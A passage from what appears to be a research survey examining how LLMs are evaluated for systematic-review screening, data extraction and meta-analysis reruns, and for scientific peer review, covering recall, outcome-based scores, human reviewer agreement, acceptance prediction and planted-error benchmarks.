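| Computational approach | Jaccard overlap | 0.37 |
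| Evaluation results | Recall | 0.30 |
| Limitations | Recall | 0.25 |

Jaccard overlap is the number of labels that the model and the human both chose, divided by the number that either chose. For the last two fields, the researchers used an LLM judge to determine whether differently worded statements matched, and corrected its results using a sample of 100 papers they had labelled. The six scores did not all come from the same model.

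The models missed most of the evidence in the last two fields, and what they did extract was often wrong. Qwen3 32B recovered 30% of the evaluation results, the most of any model, but its precision was only 0.45. Llama 3 70B had a precision of 0.92 but recovered only about 1%. A reviewer who checked only the statements in Llama's output would find few mistakes and not notice how much was missing.

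These results come from one review, and Zabaleta and Lin give no scores for proprietary models, although they describe a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 on the first four fields. Newer models can screen well. In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, five proprietary models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.98 on three topics in materials science. SciLitBench gives a reason not to assume that they would extract data as well as they screen, but it doesn't show that they would fail at it.

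Other studies report much better extraction than SciLitBench. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that the otto-SR workflow was 93.1% accurate on 4,495 data points from 495 studies, compared with 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. The project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, lists GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini-high for extraction. In *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, the model agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of the data. The type of data probably explains much of the difference. In otto-SR's test reviews, the original teams had already decided which facts they wanted, while SciLitBench requires models to extract all the results and limitations in a paper.

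Judging risk of bias is another separate task. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall ratings matched Cochrane's in 57.5% of cases for the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and in 70% for the effect of adhering to it. The otto-SR team reports near-perfect agreement (0.98) using the same assessment tool, but they used a different statistic and compared against reference ratings that people had re-examined. Screening recall would not reveal a weakness at this stage, because a review can include every eligible trial and still rely on biased ones.

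### Losses multiply

If each stage keeps a share *r*ᵢ of the relevant studies that reach it, the share left at the end is

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

A review with four stages, each with 95% recall, keeps 81% of the relevant studies. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1's lowest recall in any review was 90% for titles and abstracts and 93% for full texts. A review with both of these recall rates would keep 84% of the relevant studies.

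The largest loss of eligible papers may have come from missing full texts. Zabaleta and Lin obtained full texts for only 1,012 (56%) of the 1,819 papers that passed the first stage. If the rest would have passed full-text screening at the same rate, the review lost about 700 eligible papers at this step, several times as many as the screening models missed. With the first stage's estimated 92% recall, the finished review would then include about half of the eligible papers from the search.

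Most SciLitBench scores come from giving each stage clean, human-checked input, so they don't show how errors accumulate across stages. Zabaleta and Lin therefore also ran Llama 3.3 70B through the whole sequence on 1,000 papers. It kept 97.6% of the relevant records in title-and-abstract screening, but of the 33 papers that reached extraction, only four had every evaluated field right. This is a strict standard, since a wrong research domain would not spoil a review's conclusion, but the 97.6% was still a poor guide to the accuracy of the extracted data.

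*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) collected 422 published meta-analyses and had systems search a shared set of 140,585 articles. It scored search and selection separately to show at which of the two stages a system lost each missing paper. High recall in the search did not guarantee better screening. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its own meta-analysis workflow. The workflow's F1 for delivering complete results was 86.3% in controlled tests of separate stages, but 77.0% on seven cases run end to end. To count as complete, a number had to stay attached to the right study, comparison, outcome and time point. Accumulated errors may not explain the whole drop, because the cases in the two tests may differ in difficulty.

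### Equal recall, different answers

Losing 10% of the studies can be harmless or disastrous, depending on which ones they are. Suppose five trials test whether a drug shortens an illness. One has 2,000 participants and finds a reduction of 0.2 days. The other four have 125 participants each and find reductions of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 days. A simple meta-analysis weights each effect *y*ᵢ by its precision:

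pooled effect = Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

SE is the standard error, here 0.1 days for the large trial and 0.4 days for each small one, so the large trial gets 80% of the weight. One screening system misses the small trial with the 0.6-day effect, and another misses the large trial.

| Trials included | Recall | Pooled reduction in days | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.52 |
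| Without the small trial | 80% | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| Without the large trial | 80% | 0.90 | 0.51 to 1.29 |

Both systems have a recall of 80%, but the second makes the drug look nearly three times as effective as it is.

Kusa and colleagues proposed scoring this difference in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023). They recalculate a review's meta-analyses with only the studies that a system found, then compare the results with the originals. The main measure is the relative difference:

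relative difference = |original effect − new effect| / |original effect|

In the example, this is about 4% for the first system and 165% for the second. They also check whether the new estimate lies outside the original confidence interval (as the second system's does), whether it is too high or too low, whether its sign has changed, and whether it can still be calculated.

Kusa and colleagues removed publications at random from 32 Cochrane reviews with 824 pooled outcomes to see how much missed papers matter. Removing one publication per review lowered average recall to 92% and changed 38 outcomes (4.6%). Removing five lowered it to 63% and changed 200 outcomes (24%). They conclude that meeting the usual 95% recall target doesn't guarantee the same results as the full review.

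However, "changed" here means any difference beyond rounding. When they removed five publications, about 80 outcomes could no longer be calculated, because half of all outcomes had relied on only one or two studies. The published counts imply that only about eight of the remaining outcomes reversed direction. They also cite an earlier study of 60 Cochrane reviews, in which certain shortened searches led to the opposite conclusion in 2% of cases, with an interval of 0% to 9%. Complete reversals seem rare, but a review can still be misleading when its conclusion isn't reversed.

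*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) reproduces a Cochrane meta-analysis of two trials of a cholera vaccine. The trials found risk ratios of 0.24 and 0.55, and the pooled ratio was 0.36, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.81. A system that found only the first trial would have a recall of 50% and report a ratio of 0.24, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.30. Without the second trial's weaker effect, the vaccine would look more effective and the result much more certain.

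Outcome-based scores can change how systems rank. When Kusa and colleagues applied theirs to real ranking systems, cutting each list off after 30% of the records, every system except the top one ranked differently than it did on a standard ranking score. But they don't recommend training systems on this measure, since nobody knows the outcomes until the review is complete, and a system might learn the biases in past data.

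The method also can't be applied to the many reviews that have no meta-analysis, because there is nothing to recalculate. Where there is one, a study that leaves the average effect unchanged may still be the only one to report a serious harm or to include children. The method scores each pooled outcome separately, so it would detect the loss of a harm that the original review had pooled, but not of one that the review described only in words. Even the loss of a pooled harm would have little effect on the average score, which covers 824 outcomes.

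A system can also score well on this measure by luck. In one of their hypothetical examples, keeping only one of five studies changes the risk ratio from 2.65 to 2.63. That system would get an almost perfect outcome score with a recall of 20%, but the score would be no reason to trust it on the next review. Recall and outcome scores are most useful together, because recall measures how reliably a system finds studies and the outcome score measures how much the missed studies change the review's result.

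### Rerunning published reviews

A more direct test is to repeat a published review with LLMs and compare the conclusions. In its largest test, the otto-SR team reran and updated all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane Library, with 146,276 records. The workflow wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. Using the workflow's output, the team found newly statistically significant effects in two reviews and no longer found a significant effect in one.

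Two people reviewed every discrepancy between the workflow and the original reviews. The abstract mentions blinded adjudication for the tests of extraction and bias assessment, but not for this rerun. The web page presents the results as evidence that LLMs can conduct reviews "autonomously", but the revised abstract says that people verified the outputs before the meta-analyses. The three changes therefore came from the workflow and its human checkers together. They aren't necessarily errors, since the original reviews may have missed some of the extra studies, and others may have been published since.

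Human replications give some idea of how much change to expect. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton, Mckenzie and colleagues had two experienced reviewers repeat the full-text screening, extraction and calculations for ten reviews without seeing the original results. In eight of the ten, the estimate or the width of its interval differed from the original by more than 10%. Statistical significance changed in one, because the coordinator had not told the reviewers about a limit on follow-up time. After the reviewers saw the original results and corrected their own mistakes, five results still differed by more than 10%, but none differed in significance or direction. Their task was easier than otto-SR's, because they started with the papers that the original teams had found.

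The answer depends largely on how similar two results must be to count as a match. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) had an LLM system repeat a meta-analysis of whether LLMs are more persuasive than people. The system found five of the seven original studies and added three others. Its pooled effect was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of LLMs, with an interval of 0.059 to 0.226, compared with 0.020 in the original.

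The researchers call these conclusions broadly similar because the difference is smaller than 0.20, a tolerance from earlier work on reanalyses. By that standard, though, any result from −0.18 to 0.22 would match the original, including a finding that people are more persuasive. The original estimate lies outside the new interval, and the rerun suggests that LLMs have a small advantage where the original showed almost none.

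Taherinezhad and colleagues examined each disputed study. One of the three additions was published after the original search, and another was a preprint on a site that the original team had not searched. The third measured people's preferences rather than persuasion, and the original team's lead author judged it irrelevant. The researchers accepted that their system had made an error. They then raised recall from 71.4% to a "corrected" 85.7%, although the system had still left two of the seven original studies out of its analysis. One was missing from its search results, and it could not obtain the PDF of the other.

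They attribute the different result mainly to which studies the system found. But even for the seven effects that appear in both analyses, the system's estimates correlated only moderately with the original ones (0.69), so some of the difference may come from extracting the results or converting them to a common scale.

LLMs can also screen studies well but write a weak review. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, LLMs emulated two reviews of liver disease. They found 82% to 93% of the relevant studies and excluded 95% to 99% of the irrelevant ones, but the researchers judged the models' manuscripts suboptimal.

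Data can also leak into reruns if the system can search the web. Gumus (2026) tested this in *EvidenceAgentBench* with 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four open-weight agents searched the literature, and an LLM judge graded their answers on the direction and size of the effect, the certainty of the evidence, harms and citations. When the agents could find the review, they scored between 0.839 and 0.895 out of 1. On a subset of 40 questions, Gumus hid the review and limited the search to papers that had been available to its authors, and scores fell to between 0.320 and 0.570.

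Part of that fall reflects how hard the task was, since the agents could read only abstracts and had a limited number of steps. Their ranking changed when they had twice as many steps. But results from the open test support the same conclusion. Answers failed in 2.3% of cases when the agent had read the review, compared with 29.8% when it had never retrieved it.

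## Does agreement with human reviewers show that an AI peer reviewer is competent?

Literature screening can be scored against the list of studies included in a finished systematic review, but peer review produces only the reviewers' comments, their scores and the venue's decision. Most evaluations of AI peer reviewers have used one of these as the reference label, so they measure agreement with people. Such agreement does not by itself show competence, because an AI reviewer can agree with people for poor reasons or have good reasons to disagree.

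### Similar wording and shared comments

The simplest method measures how closely an AI review resembles a human one, in wording (ROUGE and BLEU) or in meaning (BERTScore). Reviews of machine-learning papers all sound somewhat alike, so high scores are easy to get. *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which comparing a review with human reviews of a different paper lowered its BERTScore by only 1.79 to 2.63 points, which suggests that a system could ignore the paper, write a typical review and still score nearly as well.

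A test that matches individual comments is harder to cheat. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), Liang, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Their program extracted the comments from each review and looked for pairs that made the same point.

| Share of comments that match a given human reviewer's | Nature family | ICLR |
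|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| Another human reviewer | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4, with its reviews shuffled among papers | 0.43% | 3.91% |

The last row shows that GPT-4 was not simply writing the same comments about every paper. But the overlap is a share of the system's own comments, so a system can raise it by making fewer comments. A reviewer that noted only one obvious gap in a paper would score 100% if the human had noted it too, but would score 33% if it also found two subtler errors that the human had missed.

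GPT-4 was also more likely to make a point if several people had made it. It raised 11% of the points that only one human reviewer had made about the Nature-family papers, and 32% of those that three or more had made. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 finds the major issues, but points that several people make may be the easiest to notice. A point can also be valid if only one reviewer makes it. When Loc and colleagues had an LLM check reviewers' criticisms against the papers, it upheld 94.2% of the flaws that only one reviewer had raised and 96.4% of those that several had raised. The checker was biased towards accepting criticisms, so both figures are probably too high. Of the human-raised flaws that it accepted, 83.6% had each been raised by only one reviewer.

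Newer models also overlap with human reviewers about as much as human reviewers overlap with each other. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 82 Nature-family papers. An AI reviewer recovered 27.1% of a human reviewer's points, while another human recovered 25.8%. The AI reviewers did this with about four comments per paper, compared with almost nine for humans. About a quarter of the AI comments had no human counterpart, and an overlap score counts these as failures whether they are mistakes or valid points the humans missed. When 45 scientists rated the comments for correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on the three combined, against 48.2% for the best-rated human on each paper, a difference that overlap alone would not have shown.

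*CoCoReviewBench* (2026) addresses part of this problem by scoring only the categories of comment that the human reviews cover. This avoids penalizing a system for raising a topic that no human mentioned, but the system still gets no credit for a valid new point within a covered category. Overlap also varies by venue. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports much lower overlap for Nature Communications than for ICLR, both for AI reviewers and between humans. An AI reviewer's overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without the overlap between human reviewers on the same papers.

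### Matching the scores

Two common measures compare an AI reviewer's ratings with human ones. Correlation shows whether the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, and mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the two ratings of each paper. Suppose humans rate five papers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A program that gives every paper a 5 has an error of only 1.2, although it cannot tell the papers apart. A reviewer that rates every paper three points higher than the humans do has an error of 3 but a perfect correlation.

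*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025), by Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, had five open-weight models rate 26,391 papers from their titles, keywords and abstracts. Llama 3.3 70B ranked slightly better by error than Gemma 3 27B (2.84 points versus 2.90), even though its ratings had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.009 versus 0.151 for Gemma).

Nine models then received the full texts. Their average ratings ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10, well above the human averages. The models' average errors were between 0.55 and 1.02 points on papers that humans had rated 7 or higher, but between about 4.5 and 6.2 points on papers that humans had rated 3 or lower. A program that gave every paper an 8 would show the same pattern and would look accurate on a benchmark made up mostly of accepted papers.

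*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) also found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human ratings of ICLR 2026 papers. The AI reviewers agreed much more with each other (0.49), but as in screening, this may only be because they make the same mistakes.

### Predicting acceptance

Accuracy is misleading here, as it is in screening, because a program that rejects every paper is 70% accurate if the conference accepts 30%. One remedy is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counted as half. A program that gives every paper the same score has an AUC of 0.5, whatever the acceptance rate.

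Baumann and colleagues measured how well review scores predicted acceptance decisions for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received both human reviews and reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated. The average human score had an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710. The human scores were better predictors, but that doesn't prove they were better judgements, because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have trusted the human ones more. The human averages probably also rest on more reviews per paper, since only 21% of all the reviews were AI-generated.

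A system can also make the right decision without its own review supporting it. *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split the task into a summary, a critique, suggestions and a decision, and tested six models on three collections of papers. The models' summaries, critiques and suggestions were fairly consistent with one another but did not consistently support the final decision. Models also generally predicted decisions better from the human reviewers' summaries, critiques and suggestions than from model-written ones. An accuracy score counts a correct rejection as a success even if the accompanying review lists only trivial faults.

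### How often do two human committees agree?

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper by sending about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the 2021 committees disagreed on 203 of 882 (23.0%). Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement.

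In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 they chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special recognition, and only three papers were on both lists. The committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though the members of each committee agreed among themselves.

These results show that raw accuracy is a weak test. In the table, one 2021 committee's decisions are the reference for scoring both the other committee and a program that rejects every paper. The figures are calculated from the published counts and averaged over the two committees.

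| | Other committee | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.0% | 77.3% |
| Accepted papers identified | 49% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| MCC | 0.35 | undefined |

The program has slightly higher accuracy than a committee of experts. The committee has higher balanced accuracy and MCC, but an MCC of 0.35 would be a mediocre result for a screening model.

Individual reviewers agree even less. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to measure how often independent reviewers agree on which of two papers is better. They agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the disagreement arises because different people rated the two papers, and some mark more strictly than others.

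### What ceiling does this set?

It is tempting to treat the agreement between two committees as the most that any AI reviewer could achieve. In fact the maximum is higher, because both committees are noisy and an AI reviewer could be less so. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly chosen committee would accept a particular paper. Two independent committees then disagree about it with probability

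2*p*(1 − *p*)

An ideal predictor would use each paper's exact probability of acceptance, *p*, to choose the likelier decision. Its chance of disagreeing with a committee would be the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which lies between *p*(1 − *p*) and 2*p*(1 − *p*). The upper bound is also the chance that two independent committees disagree, which averaged 23% in 2021, so the ideal predictor would match one committee's decisions between 77% and 88.5% of the time. A system that matched 95% of them would be suspect, because it may have had access to the reviews or the results.

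There is a similar limit for scores. Cortes and Lawrence model the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *f* is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, *b* is the reviewer's general strictness or leniency, and *ε* is the reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. Their estimated variances are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so personal opinion accounts for half of the variation that remains after correcting for strictness. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. If the committees' errors are independent, the scores of a reviewer who knew *f* exactly would correlate with either committee's at the square root of these figures, or about 0.75.

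Noise in the human scores can't explain AI correlations of about 0.15. Agreement this low is evidence that the models rate papers differently from people, but not that people are right. High agreement would be harder to interpret, because what human reviewers agree on may include shared prejudices. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that agree perfectly but are both wrong, because they choose papers by the number of references.

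### Why keep human reviews as a standard?

The best argument for relying on human reviews is that no other standard is available for novelty and importance. Planted errors can't show whether an idea is original enough to publish or will matter to other researchers. Baumann and colleagues, who oppose automated reviewing, say that no ground truth for paper quality exists. For novelty and importance, the opinions of several specialists may be the best label a benchmark can have, provided it treats their disagreement as information. Cortes and Lawrence also warn against removing the subjective element from reviewing. Reviewers' mistakes may do less harm if they vary than if they always exclude the same kind of paper.

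Citations are one possible substitute for agreement with reviewers. Among 414 papers accepted at a 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and citations seven years later (correlation 0.051). They did find a significant correlation among the rejected papers they could trace, and concluded that the conference was better at identifying poor papers than good ones. Accepted papers also have a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation.

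Akella and colleagues found that LLM scores were more closely related to citations than to human scores. The models may have recognised merit that the reviewers missed, but they may also have learned during training which papers were influential, because a paper with five years of citations is older than the models tested. Citations also measure attention, which a paper can get by being on a popular topic or by being wrong.

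Another option is to check claims about novelty against earlier papers. Loc and colleagues did this by searching for related work and having an LLM judge whether it supported each claim. The search found only 34% of the works that reviewers had cited, and researchers who checked the results thought the evidence was sufficient for 17% of the claims. The method also favours praise, because a claim of novelty looks supported if the search finds no similar paper, while a claim that the idea is old needs a specific earlier paper. Of the claims made by SEA, the system with the best score, 83% were that the contribution was novel, compared with 62% for humans. The method is not yet a credible replacement for a specialist's opinion.

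### Do reviews change with the quality of the paper?

A benchmark can use human judgement without requiring an AI reviewer to repeat human comments, by testing whether the AI reviews papers that people rated as good differently from those they rated as weak. Li, Xiao and colleagues did this in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025), using 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and 6,495 human reviews. They kept only papers on which the reviewers largely agreed and sorted them into good, borderline and weak. Five models then reviewed each paper.

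The researchers extracted the scientific concepts in each review, such as tasks, methods and metrics, and counted them as nodes in a graph. These are the averages for ICLR 2025:

| | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers | Change from good to weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, weaknesses | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 | +50.0% |
| GPT-4o, weaknesses | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 | +5.7% |
| Humans, strengths | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 | −42.5% |
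| GPT-4o, strengths | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 | +4.1% |

Human reviewers covered more concepts in their criticism of weak papers than of stronger ones, and fewer in their praise, while GPT-4o's reviews hardly changed. The other four models, all from the same period and since superseded, showed similar patterns.

Counting concepts is a crude way to measure criticism, though, because it doesn't show whether a criticism is correct. A system could raise its count by mentioning more technical terms whenever a paper looked poor. The comparison also favours the humans, because their own scores determined which papers counted as weak, and a reviewer who gives a low score has a reason to justify it at length. The researchers also left out papers on which reviewers disagreed, which made the quality labels more reliable but excluded many of the hard cases. Even so, several reviewers judged these papers to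 be clearly different in quality, and GPT-4o should have responded to the difference more than it did.

### PRISM's four capabilities

PRISM relies less on human reviews. In it, Loc and colleagues tested five automated reviewing systems and the original human reviewers on 600 papers, 200 each from ICLR 2026, ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025. They measured depth of analysis, support for claims about novelty, the detection and ordering of flaws, and constructiveness. The reference list of flaws included every criticism, from human or AI reviewers, that an LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) accepted after reading the paper. An AI reviewer could therefore get credit for a flaw that no human had found.

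| Reviewer | Depth | Novelty support | Critical flaws found | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.493 | 0.802 | 0.311 | 0.556 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.483 | 0.789 | 0.223 | 0.530 |
| DeepReview | 0.481 | 0.769 | 0.349 | 0.636 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.363 | 0.800 | 0.644 | 0.586 |
| SEA | 0.397 | 0.854 | 0.197 | 0.491 |
| TreeReview | 0.339 | 0.813 | 0.245 | 0.495 |

Reviewer2 found twice as many critical flaws as a typical human reviewer, and DeepReview gave more constructive feedback. Reviewer2 kept its lead when two other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as judges. However, a system that raises many points also adds many flaws to the reference list, which increases its own recall and lowers that of other reviewers.

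Loc and colleagues compared each reviewer's results on accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers found a larger share of the critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones, by 4.9 percentage points, and their scores for minor flaws, novelty and ordering also differed significantly. The researchers conclude that only human scores differ between accepted and rejected papers, but DeepReview ordered its criticisms slightly better on accepted papers, and that difference was significant too.

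The conclusion needs two other qualifications. The human reviews had influenced the decisions, so some connection between them was expected. The human results for critical flaws also varied much less from paper to paper than the AI systems' results (a standard deviation of 0.16, against 0.25 to 0.33), which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect in the human results. The lack of a significant difference for the AI systems therefore doesn't show that they treated good and bad papers alike.

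### Can a reviewer tell fatal flaws from minor ones?

Reviewers have to find flaws and judge how much each one matters. PRISM measures whether a review puts critical flaws before minor ones, but every reviewer scored about 0.97 out of 1, so the measure hardly separates them. A review whose valid flaws are all minor automatically gets a perfect score.

*What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) proposes a more detailed diagnosis with five levels. The first tests whether the accept/reject verdict is right, and the second whether the system raises the same concerns as the official reviewers. The third compares its behaviour on accepted and rejected papers. The fourth tests whether it weights each concern correctly, and the fifth whether it finds the concerns that still mattered after the authors replied.

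Jin matched each concern raised by an AI reviewer to the official concerns and used the area chair's comments to label how each official concern was resolved. The pilot, published in April 2026, covered 48 papers on AI safety and alignment, half of them accepted. The official record contained 670 concerns, 79 of which were decisive in rejecting a paper. Jin assumes that no concern about an accepted paper was decisive, so the false decisive rate is the share of an AI reviewer's concerns about accepted papers that it presents as reasons to reject.

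| System and model | Official concerns found (rejected papers) | Decisive concerns found (rejected papers) | False decisive rate (accepted papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' single prompt, Claude Opus | 44% | 68% | 49% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, Claude Opus | 44% | 65% | 36% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus | 17% | 22% | 37% |
| Liang and colleagues' single prompt, GPT-4o | 25% | 26% | 25% |
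| The AI Scientist's reviewer, GPT-4o | 22% | 37% | 55% |
| MARG, GPT-4o | 27% | 31% | 10% |

The single prompt with Claude Opus found the most decisive concerns, but it rated about half of its concerns as decisive in both accepted (49%) and rejected (52%) papers. In one accepted paper, a human reviewer had noted that an estimator lacked formal validation, a moderate problem that the authors resolved. The AI reviewer wrote that the estimator did not approximate the quantity it was supposed to measure, and called this fatal. An overlap score would count these two comments as a match.

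MARG's rate is low partly because its many minor comments dilute the total. When Jin looked only at its three most severe concerns per paper, the rate rose from 10% to 28%. For the single prompt and the AI Scientist's reviewer, both using Claude Opus, the rate among the top three was at least 90%.

The assumption that accepted papers have no decisive flaws is questionable, because a second NeurIPS committee would have rejected about half of them. Some of the "false" alarms may be serious problems that one committee overlooked or forgave. For most of the systems, an LLM also had to infer how severe each concern was meant to be. But the systems received the final, corrected versions of accepted papers and the original versions of rejected ones, which should have made the two groups easier to tell apart. The single prompt still treated them almost identically, which is a sign of poor judgement,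 at least on these 48 papers.

### Do LLM reviewers favour LLM-written papers?

An AI reviewer might also give higher scores to text that resembles its own. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looked for this in over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using word frequencies to estimate which texts an LLM had helped to write. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, LLM-assisted reviews rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher, a 0.38-point difference that looks like favouritism.

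The extra generosity of LLM-assisted reviews towards LLM-assisted papers mostly disappeared when the researchers compared human and LLM-assisted reviews of the same paper. It fell to 0.096 points, with only weak evidence that it was not due to chance (*p* = 0.058). When they grouped the papers by quality, using a human review they had set aside, the difference was not significant in any group. Their explanation is that LLM-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers are more often weak. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest.

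Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o show how a model can appear to favor LLM-assisted papers without treating them differently. Their ratings were almost always 6 or 7, whatever the quality of the paper. Suppose a model gives every paper 6.5, while humans give human-written papers an average of 5.1 and LLM-assisted papers an average of 4.2. The model's ratings are then 1.4 points above the human average for human-written papers and 2.3 points above it for LLM-assisted ones.

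The evidence doesn't rule out a smaller bias. The quality groups contained only 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers each, and a separate regression found extra leniency towards LLM-assisted papers of middling quality. These comparisons also use human ratings as the baseline, so a difference could mean either that the LLM favours machine-written prose or that people mark it down.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing a paper's text but not its research. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers without adding new experiments. AI reviewers rated the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average on a 10-point scale, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. This is consistent with models preferring their own style, but the rewriting model had also seen an AI review of each paper and could respond to its criticisms.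 Some rewrites also added interpretations that the results didn't support. A cleaner test would have an LLM and a human editor each polish the same papers without seeing reviews.

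## Do planted errors test what a peer reviewer needs to find?

Benchmark makers can't determine from human reviews which faults a paper really has, so some researchers add a fault themselves and check whether an AI reviewer finds it. The correct answer then doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper, but researchers can test only the kinds of fault they know how to add.

### How to plant an error

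To plant an error, researchers usually start by having an LLM list a paper's main claims. They pick one, and an LLM rewrites part of the text so that the claim no longer holds. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) gives an example from a paper about a spoken-language model. The original text says that the model outperforms text-only baselines and earlier speech methods. The altered text says that it outperforms all existing models, which goes beyond what the experiments tested.

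The next step is to check that the change made the paper wrong, because some changes can be harmless and a reviewer would be right to ignore them. The AI reviewer then reads the altered paper, and a judge, usually an LLM, decides whether the review names the error. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the reviews name, so it is a form of recall.

Researchers who plant an error know where it is and why it is wrong. An automated pipeline can produce over a thousand errors, some affecting central claims and others affecting details. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026), for example, plants errors at three levels of severity and also tests reviewers on clean copies. Researchers can also make new test items from papers published after a model's training data ends. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10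 psychology papers and then published them all, reasoning that anyone could repeat the exercise with 10 new papers.

### The Contradiction Benchmark

*Beyond Imitation* uses 257 papers from five AI conferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each paper into a graph of claims, evidence, methods, implementation details and theorems, with links showing what supports what. A point's distance is the number of links on the shortest path to a main claim, so main claims have distance 0. GPT-4.1 then rewrote one passage at each distance to contradict the original point, and each contradiction went into its own copy of the paper, for a total of 1,164 altered papers.

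The same team built a review system, Multi-Layered Review (MLR), which reads a paper three times. It first outlines the paper, then takes detailed and critical notes, and finally writes the review. The full system also summarises the appendix and searches the literature, but the researchers switched off both functions for this test. These are the detection rates, all with models that newer ones have since replaced:

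| System and model | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR, Claude Sonnet 4, four reviews | 73.4% | 47.2% | 31.7% | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| MLR, Claude Sonnet 4, one review | 60.8% | 32.4% | 19.6% | 12.9% | 28.3% |
| Liang and colleagues' pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.4% | 22.8% | 7.8% | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| Liang and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 6.4% |
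| The AI Scientist's reviewer, o4-mini | 11.2% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| AgentReview, GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.3% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 6.0% |

The first row counts an error as found if any of the four reviews names it. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude in Liang and colleagues' pipeline raised detection by 10 percentage points, but the change of model may not account for the whole gain, because the Claude version also read past the 6,500-token limit at which the original cuts papers off. MLR's three separate readings seem to matter less than its instructions. When the researchers combined the three readings into one prompt, a single review still found 24.8% of the errors in a subset of the benchmark.

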